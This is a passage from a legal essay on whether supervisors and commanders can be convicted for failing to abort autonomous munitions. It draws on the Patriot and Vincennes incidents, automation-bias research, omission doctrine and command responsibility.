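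The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development website, gives a longer interval of three minutes from the misclassification to the aircraft's destruction. Both figures can be right, since the longer one includes the missile's flight as well as the decision. An investigator should establish when a period starts and ends before telling a court how much time somebody had.

The crew were poorly prepared to use the minute they had. Their training taught them to react quickly and trust the system, and it focused on generic threats instead of false alarms. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they knew less than they should have about other aircraft nearby. American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command found no negligence by the crew and that nobody faced charges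 or discipline. In the British account, the crew launched the missile themselves, so the case is better evidence of how people decide to fire than of how they fail to stop a weapon.

The second shootdown, which FlightGlobal (2004) dates to April 2, is closer to the supervisor's situation. After the loss of the Tornado, Patriot units kept the system in automatic mode but put their launchers on standby, apparently so that someone would take a second look before anything fired. Radar interference then produced a false ballistic missile track. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) recounts that the tactical director at battalion level ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." The director meant only to prepare, but because the batteries were in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. There was no ballistic missile to intercept, and the Patriot missile homed in on a US Navy F-18.

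An Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director for not terminating the engagement after launch, because it judged that there was enough evidence at the time to do so. Hawley calls this hindsight bias and doubts that the launch crew ever knew for certain that they had engaged an F-18. Both could be partly right. People who study the data afterwards already know which part of it matters, so even if the evidence was on the consoles, a criminal court would have to ask whether a person could have found and understood it while the missile was in the air.

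### What the later study of Patriot crews found

Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, led a study of why the shootdowns happened. In the summer and autumn of 2004 the team read the boards of inquiry's documents, interviewed people around Fort Bliss in Texas, where the Army trained its air defence units, and observed Patriot training and operations. It was a case study with no comparison group, so it cannot show how often a better-trained crew would have stopped the missiles. Hawley had warned the Army about the automatic mode in 1992, which makes the diagnosis more credible but also gave Hawley some stake in it.

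The team traced much of the crews' behaviour to decisions others had made years earlier. Operational tests had shown that the software sometimes misclassified aircraft, but operator training did not include this information. Crews practised fixed routines, and the Army tended to put inexperienced people in key positions. According to Hawley, this resulted in automation bias, an unwarranted reliance on a machine that leads people to monitor it badly and accept its recommendations.

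Long periods of inactivity made this worse. Major General Michael Vane, who commissioned the study, described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Operators who have had little to do are slower to notice a fault and then slower to take control. Hawley concludes that a system with an inadequately trained crew is in practice fully automated, and that it is in many respects unreasonable to expect people to supervise a complex automated system reliably.

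That conclusion may be too pessimistic as a general rule. CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias* compares the Army's use of Patriot with the Navy's use of its Aegis combat system. It finds that organisations can use the same technologies in very different ways, and treats training and policy as influences on automation bias. In a criminal case, the supervisor's own training record therefore matters more than the average performance of supervisors. A well-trained operator watching one munition cannot rely, as a defence, on what happened to an exhausted crew with an incomplete picture of the airspace.

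### The USS Vincennes

More time does not always help. On July 3, 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people aboard. According to the US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), the captain, Will Rogers, decided to fire about 3 minutes and 40 seconds after becoming aware of the aircraft as a possible threat, compared with the 9 seconds in the bus example.

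The ship's Aegis system worked correctly, and its recordings show the airliner climbing throughout, but crew members reported that it was descending, as an attacking aircraft might. Between 20 and 30 seconds after the first of those reports, the captain decided to fire. The crew had also misidentified the airliner as an F-14 fighter. This was probably because an operator left his equipment interrogating the area around the airport for almost 90 seconds and picked up a signal from a military aircraft on the ground there.

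Navy medical staff who advised the investigators suggested that stress and fixation on the task had played a part. They thought one key crew member had unconsciously distorted the data to fit an attack he already expected, an error they called "scenario fulfillment". Meanwhile, the ship was fighting Iranian gunboats and turning hard enough to throw equipment around the control room.

The investigators thought the captain might not have fired if he had relied only on the system's own data. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff gave the altitude reports less weight and doubted that they had determined the captain's decision. Neither the investigators nor the chairman found culpable conduct. They were judging their own side, so their view of blame deserves some caution, but this does not affect the recorded altitudes.

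The errors on the Vincennes were the opposite of automation bias, because the crew believed one another over a machine that was right. The case also involved a decision to fire rather than a failure to stop an attack. Still, it shows that a court cannot infer that people understood a situation merely from how long they had to study it. The comparison also partly counts against the supervisor, who had a picture in which a bus was visible, while Rogers's crew had to identify an unseen aircraft from numbers and radio signals during a battle.

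### Experiments on deferring to a machine

In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested more directly how people respond when a machine's advice conflicts with other evidence. They gave students a simulated flight task, some with a computer that monitored the instruments and some without. The computer was usually right. Students who had it noticed only 59 per cent of the events it failed to point out, while students without it noticed 97 per cent. When the computer gave wrong advice, students followed it about 65 per cent of the time, even though their other instruments were accurate and contradicted it. A supervisor faces much the same conflict when a weapon system labels a picture of a bus "tank".

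*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024), by Colin Holbrook and colleagues, used a task closer to the military setting. In two experiments, several hundred volunteers in total acted as drone operators, identifying briefly shown targets as enemies or civilians and deciding whether to fire. A robot then gave an opinion generated at random. When it disagreed, participants changed their minds in most cases, and their accuracy fell from about 70 per cent to about 50, no better than guessing.

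These results make it believable that a supervisor looked at a bus and accepted that it was a tank. They do not show how often this would happen with a clear picture, because the volunteers in the 2024 experiments had seen their targets only briefly and were unsure to begin with. No lives were at stake either, although the researchers tried to make them take the decisions seriously.

Experience with AI also seems to affect how much people rely on it. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft with advice from a person or an AI. People with the least experience of AI tended to distrust it, those with a little knowledge were the most inclined to over-rely on it, and the effect levelled off among people who knew more. Soldiers may also differ from the general public, and *What is Human in Judgment?*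 (2026) compares the two using participants from the US Military Academy. A court should be wary of an expert who applies a percentage from a student experiment to a trained operator.

Recent operations suggest the same thing as the experiments, though the evidence is less rigorous. The Israeli outlet +972 Magazine reported that soldiers using Lavender, an AI system that marked people in Gaza as targets, often served as a "rubber stamp". One source said they spent about 20 seconds on each target, mostly to check that the person was male, as Bo recounts. *Human oversight won’t solve AI warfare’s risks* (Keating, 2026) describes how a false intelligence report that an analyst produced with AI led the US military to prepare to board a Chinese ship. Aircraft were already in the air when someone discovered the error. People were in the loop in both cases, and the same bias is probably more dangerous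 when they are on the loop.

Lawyers should distinguish automation bias from incapacity. A supervisor who believes the software's label has the physical ability and time to press the abort control but sees no need to, so automation bias is mainly a defence about knowledge. Overload, by contrast, can cause incapacity. A supervisor who never reached the picture of the bus, because two other alerts came first, may have been unable to save the passengers however sceptical they were of the software.

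### One person and many weapons

Research on supervising several weapons at once helps to show when operators become overloaded. Mary Cummings and Stephanie Guerlain (2007) had US Navy personnel redirect simulated missiles in flight, and found that they performed worse with 16 missiles than with 8 or 12. How many missiles they could handle depended on how busy they were, and performance suffered once tasks occupied them for more than about 70 per cent of the time.

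Later software raised the number of machines a person could direct. Julie Adams and colleagues at Oregon State University reported in 2023 that one person had commanded a swarm of more than 100 drones and ground robots in military field exercises, although that person's estimated workload occasionally crossed the overload threshold. A swarm's commander gives it tasks as a group, but a supervisor who must catch a misidentified bus has to look at individual targets, and the number of simultaneous alerts matters more than the number of machines. The exercises would therefore give a military only weak support for claiming that eight munitions are easily manageable.

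An investigator can estimate the supervisor's workload for a given strike fairly simply. If the unit expected ten alerts a minute and each took 4 seconds to check, the supervisor would be busy for 40 seconds of every minute, or 67 per cent of the time. That is just below the level at which the Navy personnel began to struggle. The estimate assumes that alerts arrive evenly, but in a real attack on a column of vehicles they would probably come in bursts.

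### Supervisors who absorb the blame

If militaries know that people supervise machines badly, they may keep a supervisor mainly to have someone to hold responsible. The best-known name for this problem is the "moral crumple zone", from *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. A moral crumple zone is a person who absorbs the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it, and so protects the technology's reputation.

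Elish's account of the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447 shows how this works. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, the autopilot disconnected and left the pilots to fly by hand, and 4 minutes and 20 seconds later the aircraft hit the Atlantic, killing all 228 people aboard. The pilots had made a basic error by raising the nose when they should have lowered it. But automation had left the junior pilots with little practice at flying by hand, and the stall warning came back on when they did lower the nose. News reports focused on the pilots' mistakes and mentioned further down that Airbus had already begun replacing the sensors on this model because of icing.

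The closest parallel to a weapon's supervisor is the safety driver of an Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in March 2018. The car's software misidentified the pedestrian, and the car's built-in automatic braking did not work while the software was driving. The driver was looking down just before the crash. Within days the local police chief suggested that Uber was probably not at fault. Bo's *Are Programmers in or out of Control* notes that prosecutors dropped the criminal investigation of the company in March 2019. But the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of supervised probation.

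Elish describes how the public assigns blame, mainly in the United States, and does not offer a theory of legal liability. Not every failure produces a moral crumple zone. When a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, its operators could not see the malfunction, and blame fell on the software and the manufacturer. The argument therefore gives a court reason to check whether a supervisor's control was real before treating their job title as proof of it, but it does not show that the supervisor is innocent. Bo adds the legal scholar Jonathan Kwik's idea of a "forced error", a human mistake that earlier faults in the system made inevitable.

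The capacity requirement addresses part of Elish's concern. A court that applies it properly must acquit someone who had half a second to act, or whose abort control did not work. The requirement protects supervisors less well when they in theory had just enough time, because a judge who knows that the target was a bus may find it hard to imagine how anyone could have failed to recognize it. The Army board's view of the tactical director may be an example.

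### Fault in accepting or staffing the post

The main reply to Elish is that a person may be at fault for getting into a position where they cannot do their job. For example, a driver who falls asleep cannot steer, but criminal courts can convict them for continuing to drive when they felt drowsy. Someone who agrees to supervise 40 munitions, knowing that they can follow only five, may likewise be at fault for accepting a task that protects civilians when they cannot perform it.

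The comparison is weaker for soldiers, who cannot easily decline a post. A supervisor who reports that there are too many munitions to watch, and then does their best, has probably done all that the law can require. One who says nothing, or who cannot keep up because they are drinking or watching a film on duty, has a much poorer excuse. The supervisor's earlier messages to the commander could therefore be as important as the video as evidence.

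The fault will more often lie with whoever decided how to staff the post than with the watcher. The Army had evidence from its own tests that Patriot misclassified aircraft, and after the 1991 Gulf War it used less experienced crews and trained them less. Those decisions affected what the crews could achieve in 2003 more than anything the crews did in the final minute. A commander who assigns one tired person to watch eight munitions near a busy road is making a similar decision. Someone who launches a weapon that nobody can realistically stop may be liable for the launch itself.

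Bad staffing is easier to prove than to prosecute as a war crime. The careless decision comes hours or months before the strike, when nobody intends to hit civilians, and negligence is not enough for the crimes of attacking or killing them. Vuletić (2025), in *Accountability in Autonomous Combat*, proposes a new offence of negligent deployment of autonomous weapon systems for such cases. Until states adopt something like it, prosecutors will mostly have to rely on military offences such as neglect of duty, unless the person responsible foresaw the danger clearly enough to be reckless and the court accepts recklessness as sufficient for a war crime.

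### Whether the three watchers could have saved the second bus

The supervisor probably could have stopped the attack in time. Nine seconds is short, but there was only one alert, the picture showed a bus, and the abort needed no one's permission as far as the example specifies. If the supervisor also recognised the first wreck, they had most of a minute to halt or pause the munitions and good reason to be ready for the next alert. The answer would change if other munitions had locked on at the same time, or if the unit had given the supervisor other work that made them look away from the screen. A timely abort would very likely have saved the passengers, provided the system was reliable and the munition would not have fallen on the bus anyway.

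The commander had slightly less time, because their order had to pass through another person. If speaking took 2 seconds and the supervisor needed 2 more to react, the commander had 5 of the 9 seconds to recognise the bus. Without some sign of earlier disobedience, the commander would struggle to argue convincingly that the supervisor, a soldier sitting beside them, would have ignored the order.

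The observer could not abort the attack or order anyone else to, so they had no usable time. If their task was to warn the supervisor, the calculation of available time has to include the delay on the voice link and the time needed to say which munition was about to hit a bus. A warning about the second lock-on might have come too late, but if the observer had reported straight after the first strike that the software had taken a bus for a tank, the supervisor would have had ample time to act.

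The example does not give the time of lock-on for the first bus, so nobody can calculate the usable time. If that munition also locked on 12 seconds before impact, the supervisor again had 9 usable seconds, but no earlier error to warn them.

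## Whether the supervisor can be convicted of committing the crime by doing nothing

A supervisor who fails to stop an attack has not necessarily committed a war crime, even if they had a duty to abort it, knew it would kill civilians and had time to act. The treaties define unlawful attacks with the active verbs "directs", "launches" and "makes". Someone who watches a munition fly into a bus has not obviously done any of these things, so a conviction depends on whether the court accepts that a person can commit the crime by omission.

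*Criminal Responsibility by Omission for Failures to Stop Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Marta Bo, 2023) applies this doctrine and examines two conditions most closely, a legal duty to act and the capacity to act. The prosecutor must also prove the mental state that the offence requires and, if the offence is defined by a harm, that the harm followed. *Improper Omission* (Roth, 2019) adds that the failure must be comparable to committing the crime by an act, which is the most difficult condition here.

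Roth's title refers to a distinction in German law between "proper" and "improper" omissions. A proper omission is a failure to act that is itself a crime, such as unjustifiably delaying the return of prisoners of war. An improper omission is a breach of a duty found outside criminal law, which the court treats as a way of committing an ordinary crime, such as murder. Proper omissions are so rare in international law that Opinio Juris' *A Word on Criminal Omission and its Prominence in International Criminal Law* (2022) calls it questionable whether any exist. No treaty makes failing to suspend an attack a crime in itself, so the case against the supervisor must rest on improper omission.

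### Additional Protocol I

Article 86(1) of the protocol obliges states to repress grave breaches that result from a failure to act "when under a duty to do so". Bo reads this as treating acts and omissions alike for grave breaches, including attacks on civilians. The text supports that reading, and the duty to suspend an attack meets Article 86's requirement of a duty to act.

However, Article 86 imposes duties on states and does not itself create an offence. A state that copied the list of grave breaches into its criminal code without adding a rule on omissions has arguably failed to carry out the protocol, but its prosecutors still have no offence to charge. Bo notes that whether a court could rely on Article 86 directly depends on the country's constitution. A British court could not, because treaties have no effect in British law until Parliament enacts them. A Dutch court can apply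 some treaty provisions directly, but Article 86 may be too general to support a criminal conviction. Grave breaches also exist only in wars between states, so prosecutors cannot use this route if the enemy is a rebel group.

Customary law might fill the gap. Bo and colleagues' report for SIPRI (2022), a peace research institute in Stockholm, quotes Paola Gaeta's view that a customary rule on commission by omission is available to states that want it, but that they are free to do otherwise. On that view, custom permits a state to convict the supervisor, but a prosecutor cannot rely on the rule if their state has not adopted it. Roth goes further and thinks that the practice of states and tribunals is dense enough to make the rule customary. Most scholars disagree because the rule's conditions are so uncertain. Roth replies that they are demanding a precision that only written law can have.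 That is a fair point about custom in general, but an accused person can reasonably expect precision from any rule under which they could be imprisoned.

### Earlier international trials

Courts have convicted people for war crimes that they merely allowed to happen. In December 1944 a German captain in Essen, Erich Heyer, sent three captured British airmen through the town and told their escort not to interfere if civilians attacked them. A crowd killed all three while the escort stood by. A British military court convicted both Heyer and the escort. Like the supervisor, the escort was there to guard against a danger and did not stop it. But the charge was being "concerned in the killing", which covered helpers as well as killers, so the court did not have to decide whether the escort had committed the crime himself.

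In 1947 an American tribunal acquitted Erhard Milch, a field marshal in the Luftwaffe, of responsibility for medical experiments on prisoners. As Roth recounts, Milch had the power to stop the experiments, but his duties concerned building and delivering aircraft, and the judges held that having the power to stop a crime does not by itself create a duty to do so. Roth suspects that a modern court would find this too formal. The ruling would still help the observer in the bus example, who had neither the power nor the duty to intervene.

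The Yugoslavia tribunal accepted from 1999 that a person can commit a crime by omission, although its statute did not mention this. Its judgments on omission are a weaker precedent than this suggests, because most concern people who assisted someone else's crime or took part in a group's criminal plan, and because, according to *Criminal Responsibility for Omissions in ICTY and ICTR Jurisprudence*, a survey of the case law, the judges left the doctrine's foundations largely unexplained.

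Judges also disagreed about where the duty must come from. The appeal judges in the case of Duško Tadić referred to a duty imposed by a rule of criminal law, whereas later trial judges accepted duties under the law of war. The supervisor's duty to suspend would fail the *Tadić* test because it belongs to the law of war. Roth thinks the test makes no sense because a criminal rule that requires a specific act would already create a proper omission, so the prosecutor would not need the doctrine. This seems right, but a defence lawyer could still cite *Tadić*.

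### The provision dropped from the Rome Statute

The Rome Statute has no general rule on omissions, but the draft that went to the Rome conference in 1998 contained one in Article 28, which Roth reproduces. It would have made a person liable for intentionally or knowingly failing to avoid the result of an offence when they were able to. The person also had to have an existing obligation "under this Statute" to avoid the result, or to have created the danger that led to the crime. Many of the article's words were in square brackets, which marked points on which governments had not agreed.

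France led the opposition. Its delegates argued that French law did not recognise commission by omission and that the provision would violate the principle of legality, which bars punishment for conduct that was not already criminal. Roth is not fully persuaded by the first argument, since French law has many specific offences of failing to act and a broad concept of negligence, which cover much of the same conduct. The conference deleted the article and gave its number to the rule on command responsibility. In *Revisiting Omission Liability at the ICC*, Banyal (2021) follows the German scholar Kai Ambos in attributing the gap to a lack of consensus among the delegates.

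Bo reports that scholars are still divided over what the deletion means, and cites Roth, Ambos, Duttwiler and Per Saland, the Swedish diplomat who chaired the negotiations on these principles. Those who think the court can still convict for omissions have several arguments:

- The delegates failed to agree on the conditions of liability, which is different from agreeing that omissions should go unpunished. Roth, borrowing a phrase from Ambos, calls the deletion a "missed opportunity".
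- The statute punishes "conduct", a word that can include doing nothing.
- Article 22 requires judges to interpret the definitions of crimes strictly, but arguably leaves them more freedom with the general rules on who is responsible for a crime.
- Where the statute and international law are silent, Article 21 lets judges use general principles drawn from national laws, and most national systems accept commission by omission. Ambos (1999), in *General Principles of Criminal Law in the Rome Statute*, expected the court to do this often.

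In the 2013 chapter *Omission, in Particular Command Responsibility*, Ambos concludes that international criminal law does contain a general liability for omissions. According to Roth, he bases this on general principles of law, not custom. Ambos was a member of the German delegation in Rome, and Germany has the most developed law on omissions.

On the other side, a judge who supplies the conditions that governments could not agree on is in effect restoring the article they deleted. The statute also expressly makes superiors liable for omissions, and a defence lawyer could argue that this provision would be unnecessary if omissions were already punishable. The scholar Gideon Boas calls command responsibility the only true form of omission liability in international criminal law. Roth considers this extreme because tribunals have also convicted people of assisting crimes by omission, but those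 tribunals were not applying the Rome Statute.

Roth is probably right that the deletion was not meant as a ban. But the absence of a ban does not give the court a rule to apply, and national systems that accept the doctrine differ over which duties count and how certain it must be that acting would have prevented the harm. ICC judges have given one small sign of openness, in a footnote to a 2014 pre-trial decision on Bosco Ntaganda, where they accepted that a person could induce a crime by omission.

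Even the deleted article might not have covered the supervisor, because their duty to suspend the attack comes from Protocol I rather than from "this Statute", and the person who launched the weapon created the danger.

### Failure to suspend as evidence of intent

Knut Dörmann, who wrote a commentary on the Elements of Crimes, takes a narrower view. As Bo describes it, breaching the duty to take precautions is not in itself a crime, and failing to suspend an attack is a war crime only to the extent that it shows an intention to attack civilians.

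Using the omission as evidence of intention works reasonably well against someone who both launched the munitions and watched them. If they see a bus on the screen and let the munition continue, a court may infer that they never cared what it hit. The inference is not very strong, because a person can launch a weapon in good faith and become indifferent 40 seconds later. The approach works badly against a supervisor who took no part in the launch. Intention must accompany an act, and on Dörmann's view the omission does not seem to count as one. Unless the court also accepts commission by omission, it would have proof of the supervisor's guilty mind but no criminal act to convict them of.

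### Attacks and killings

The answer depends heavily on whether the offence consists of conduct or of a result. Bo observes that commission by omission seems to be limited to crimes of result, in which the law forbids causing a harm such as a death. This limit is fairly intuitive, since a parent who lets a child starve has caused a death in a sense that most people recognise, while it is strange to say that someone committed perjury by failing to speak.

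The doctrine therefore fits Protocol I, which requires death or serious injury, better than the Rome Statute, which does not. If the second munition had missed the bus and exploded in a field, the supervisor would have had no harm to answer for under the protocol. At the ICC, a person who had intentionally directed the munition at the bus would still be guilty, but it is difficult to see how the supervisor directed it by doing nothing.

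A supervisor can arguably commit a conduct crime by omission, because an attack lasts for some time and a supervisor who can end it is allowing the forbidden conduct to continue. Roth also rejects the idea that omissions can relate only to results. But a court would have to accept two disputed propositions, that the Rome Statute covers omissions and that liability for them extends to conduct crimes.

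A prosecutor at the ICC could avoid the second dispute by charging wilful killing, or murder if the conflict is a civil war. The Elements of Crimes treat "killed" as interchangeable with "caused death", and a person can cause death by failing to prevent it. But wilful killing covers only victims protected by the Geneva Conventions, and the convention on civilians mainly protects those in the hands of the enemy. It may not protect passengers on a bus in territory that the attacker does not control. The murder charge does not have this limit, so the supervisor could be easier to convict if the enemy is a rebel group.

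### Whether the supervisor could have foreseen the charge

The French objection about legality would apply even if everyone agreed that the supervisor behaved terribly. According to Ambos, the principle of legality requires that the law be written, exist before the conduct, be clear, and not be extended by analogy. A defence lawyer would argue that "directing an attack" describes people who send weapons at targets, and that applying it to someone who sat still is an analogy the statute forbids.

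The prosecutor could reply that the supervisor was not taken by surprise, because the military trained them to abort unlawful attacks and gave them a button to do so. The Nuremberg judges dismissed a similar complaint about the charge of aggression, reasoning that someone who attacks a neighbouring state in defiance of treaties must know he is doing wrong. But as Ambos points out, the Rome Statute adopts a stricter version of the principle than they did. A supervisor may also know that letting the munition continue is wrong, and even punishable as neglect of duty, but have no reason to think it is the war crime of directing an attack against civilians.

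The objection is therefore strong against that charge. It is much weaker against a charge of killing, because people in most countries can foresee that someone whose job was to prevent a death may count as having killed the victim by letting it happen. It is weakest where a national code states this rule explicitly.

### National law

Section 13 of the German Criminal Code is the best-known equivalence clause, meaning a provision that treats certain omissions as equal to acts. In the translation that Roth quotes, it contains three rules:

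- A person who fails to avert a result that is an element of an offence is liable only if the law makes them responsible for ensuring that it does not occur.
- The omission must also be "equivalent to the realization of the statutory elements of the offence" by a positive act.
- The court may reduce the sentence.

Germany's separate code of international crimes adopts the general rules of its criminal law, so section 13 applies to war crimes too. Here the result is the passengers' deaths, and the supervisor's responsibility comes from being the guarantor, the person charged with controlling a dangerous weapon. Equivalence is easy to establish for a killing, since the offence does not specify a method, but it would again be harder to establish for a charge of directing an attack. The court may reduce the sentence, and where the penalty would be life imprisonment, the reduction lowers the minimum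 to three years.

Switzerland's clause puts more weight on blame. In the English translation, the test is whether the person's conduct was "as culpable as" actively committing the offence, although Roth considers that translation imprecise. A Swiss court might therefore distinguish between a supervisor who wanted the passengers to die and one who hesitated for too long, even if both had the same duty.

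English law has no equivalence clause. Judges have instead built up a list of situations in which a person must act, and several of the cases are close to the supervisor's position. In 1902 a court convicted a railway gatekeeper named Pittwood of manslaughter after he went to lunch and left a level crossing open, and a train killed a man on a hay cart. Pittwood's duty to act came from his job. In 1918 the Court of Criminal Appeal upheld the murder convictions of a father and his partner who had starved his young daughter, which shows that an omission can be murder if the person has the required intent.

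If the supervisor also launched the munitions, an English prosecutor might not need to rely on an omission. In 1967 a motorist named Fagan drove onto a policeman's foot, perhaps by accident, and then refused to move the car. The judges held that assault requires an act, but that driving onto the foot and staying there was one continuing act, which became criminal once Fagan decided to stay. A court could similarly treat the launch and flight of a munition as a continuing act by the person who launched it. This argument would not help the prosecutor against a supervisor who took over after someone else had launched the munitions.

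British service law applies English criminal law to soldiers abroad, so these cases could matter in a court martial. They also allow a conviction on a lower standard of fault than any war crime in the treaties requires, because gross negligence can be enough for manslaughter. SIPRI notes that ordinary American laws on negligent killing could also cover some conduct in war. Soldiers are normally immune from prosecution for lawful acts of war, but a supervisor who breached the duty to suspend would struggle to claim that immunity.

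### Bo's proposed treaty duty

Commission by omission applies only if a supervisor can stop the weapon. If a military removes the supervisor or makes the weapon too fast for anyone to stop, the doctrine no longer applies to the attack itself. Bo therefore proposes a treaty obligation to ensure meaningful human control over autonomous weapons. States would have to write this obligation into their military laws and rules of engagement as specific duties for named roles, and ensure that the people in those roles could carry them out. Criminal liability would still require a clear duty and the ability to carry it out.

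The proposal would do much to settle who had the duty, and would stop militaries from avoiding liability by removing human oversight. But while a weapons treaty can create a duty to stop an attack, the ICC would still lack a rule that treats breaching that duty as committing the crime. Adding one would require amending the Rome Statute, and amendments to that part of the statute take effect only after seven-eighths of the member states have ratified them. Bo acknowledges that a wider gap would remain at the ICC. After the outcome of the UN conference in November 2026, neither the proposal nor the amendment looks close to adoption.

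A more serious objection is that the duty would put the blame on low-ranking operators. The person with the abort button is the easiest to identify, has the clearest duty and appears on the recording doing nothing. The officials who bought a weapon that misidentifies buses as tanks, or decided that one person could watch eight munitions, are further from the deaths and rarely have the intention that a war crime requires. The duty is meant to ensure accountability, but it could create more of the scapegoats that Elish calls moral crumple zones.

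Bo's conditions address part of this objection. A supervisor without the time, training or equipment to intervene would have a defence, and Bo wants states to identify everyone who has a duty of control, taking account of how militaries spread decisions among many people. But prosecutors choose whom to charge, and they tend to choose cases they can win. The objection would be much weaker if the treaty gave commanders and procurement officials duties as specific as the operator's, such as a maximum number of weapons per supervisor. Prosecutors could then show that a senior officer had broken a rule, not just managed the unit badly.

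### The likely result for the second bus

The table assumes that the supervisor recognised a bus full of civilians, had 9 usable seconds and let the munition continue:

| Legal basis | Charge | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Protocol I, in a state that accepts commission by omission | Attacking civilians, causing death | Conviction |
| Protocol I, in a state with no rule on omissions | The same | Acquittal, unless the court can apply Article 86 directly |
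| Rome Statute | Directing an attack against civilians | Acquittal |
| Rome Statute | Wilful killing, or murder in a civil war | Uncertain, but stronger for murder |
| German law | Killing by omission | Conviction, perhaps with a reduced sentence |
| English law | Murder or manslaughter | Conviction, at least for manslaughter |

The ICC would probably not convict, on any charge, a supervisor who was unsure what the vehicle was but saw a serious risk that it was a civilian bus. German courts could still convict the supervisor of an intentional killing if they had accepted that risk, and an English court could convict them of manslaughter. If the supervisor sincerely believed the label "tank", they could be convicted only on a charge based on negligence.

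For the first bus, the supervisor probably lacked the mental state for a war crime under any of these laws. A national court could still consider a charge of negligent killing if the picture had clearly shown a bus and the supervisor was not watching. The prosecutor's choice of court and charge matters most for the second bus, because one court could convict the supervisor of murder while another could find that the same conduct was not a war crime.

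## Whether the commander is liable under command responsibility

The commander in the bus example sat beside the supervisor, saw the same picture and said nothing. Command responsibility is the form of liability that best fits this conduct, because the prosecutor does not have to show that the commander ordered the crime or contributed to it. But it requires a crime by a subordinate, and when an autonomous weapon does the killing, there may be no subordinate who committed one.

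### The elements

A prosecutor must prove four things:

- A subordinate of the accused committed a crime or was about to.
- The accused had effective control over that subordinate.
- The accused knew of the crime, or had whatever constructive knowledge the court accepts.
- The accused failed to take necessary and reasonable measures to prevent or punish it.

Effective control means the material ability to prevent or punish crimes. Rank is evidence of it but does not prove it. *A Weapon is No Subordinate* (Spadaro 2023) lists the signs of control that the ICC's trial judges looked for in Jean-Pierre Bemba's case, including the power to give orders and have them obeyed, to discipline or replace people, and to send units into battle and withdraw them. A supply-branch colonel visiting the control room outranks the supervisor but may have no effective control over them, whereas the captain running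 the shift probably does.

The Rome Statute also requires that the crime occur "as a result of" the commander's failure to exercise proper control. *Autonomous Cyber Weapons and Command Responsibility* (Buchan and Tsagourias, 2020) describes how ICC judges have disagreed about this requirement. In Bemba's case, the trial judges thought it was enough that proper control would have prevented the crimes. Other judges would accept a high probability that it would have prevented them, and two saw no need for a causal link. The dispute would hardly affect the second bus, because one spoken order would very likely have saved the passengers. It matters more when a commander is charged with failing to punish a crime, since that failure comes after the crime and cannot have caused it.

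### The trial of General Yamashita

Forms of command responsibility date back to at least 1439, when an ordinance of Charles VII of France made captains answer for abuses by members of their companies (Sehrawat, 2021, *Autonomous Weapon System and Command Responsibility*). The modern doctrine dates from the trial of Tomoyuki Yamashita, who took command of Japan's army in the Philippines in October 1944. As American forces retook the islands, Japanese troops murdered tens of thousands of civilians, many in Manila.

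The prosecutors charged Yamashita with failing to control his troops, not with ordering the killings. He answered that the American advance had wrecked his communications, that he had not known about the killings, and that he had little authority over the naval troops in Manila. An American military commission convicted him in December 1945. The US Supreme Court declined to intervene, holding that commanders must take the measures within their power that are appropriate in the circumstances to protect civilians and prisoners. Justice Frank Murphy, one of two dissenters, objected that the charge did not allege that Yamashita knew of the crimes. The Americans hanged Yamashita in February 1946.

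Lawyers still disagree about whether the commission thought Yamashita knew about the crimes, thought he must have known, or did not care whether he knew. Later courts have required actual or constructive knowledge. A commander with a live feed could seldom argue, as Yamashita did, that he was cut off from events, but could still argue, as Yamashita also did, that the people committing the crimes were not really under his control.

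### Whether the weapon can be the subordinate

Some lawyers would treat the weapon itself as the subordinate, which avoids the need to find a guilty human one. Russell Buchan and Nicholas Tsagourias argue for this with autonomous cyber weapons, such as a program that searches a network for systems to destroy, and most of their reasoning would also apply to a munition. A commander can instruct, monitor, correct, replace and withdraw a weapon, much as with soldiers, and weapons and soldiers both belong to an organised system of command. They consider a weapon to be under effective control if the commander can follow it in real time and abort its operations, but accept that control becomes doubtful when the weapon is very fast or out of contact.

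Alessandra Spadaro replies that commanders take the same decisions about every weapon they have, yet nobody regards a howitzer as a subordinate. Other signs of effective control, such as promotion and discipline, make sense only for people. Military training also assumes that soldiers have common sense and a basic morality, and a soldier who receives authority also takes on responsibility. Control over a tool therefore differs from control over a person, even if both involve giving instructions.

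Spadaro has the better argument. The resemblance shows that the commander controls the weapon, but anyone who uses a weapon is already expected to control it under the law of war. Treating that control as command would also have an odd result in the bus example. The supervisor has the abort button and so the most direct control over the munitions, which might make the supervisor a commander with eight subordinates. Buchan and Tsagourias could answer that effective control requires a working system of command, not just control at one moment. But the commander in the example can stop a munition only by giving an order to a human.

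A narrower argument is that the word "subordinate" can cover a weapon. Ford, a US Army lawyer, notes in *Autonomous Weapons and International Law* that dictionary definitions of the word include things, and that prosecutors at the ICTY could identify a unit without naming the soldiers in it. Neither point gives the argument much support, because a unit, unlike a weapon, consists of people who can commit crimes. Ford also concedes that a machine is not a subordinate under the Geneva Conventions, and that a weapon autonomous enough to disobey would break the superior-subordinate relationship.

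The two sides also disagree about whether a commander can meet the duty to punish when a weapon does the killing. Commanders must punish crimes or report them to someone who can, and a weapon cannot be put on trial. Spadaro concludes that nobody can have effective control over a weapon in the legal sense, since effective control means being able to carry out these duties. Buchan and Tsagourias point out that the Rome Statute requires commanders to "repress" crimes, which the judges in Bemba's trial defined with words such as "subdue" and "restrain". A commander could do that to a weapon by correcting its software or taking it out of service.

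Spadaro's conclusion is less secure on this point. Courts define effective control as the ability to prevent *or* punish, so a commander who can switch a weapon off arguably has effective control even without the ability to punish. But the ICTY's statute required superiors to punish "the perpetrators", which plainly meant people, and few would say that updating a weapon's software represses a crime.

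### Whether the outward act is enough

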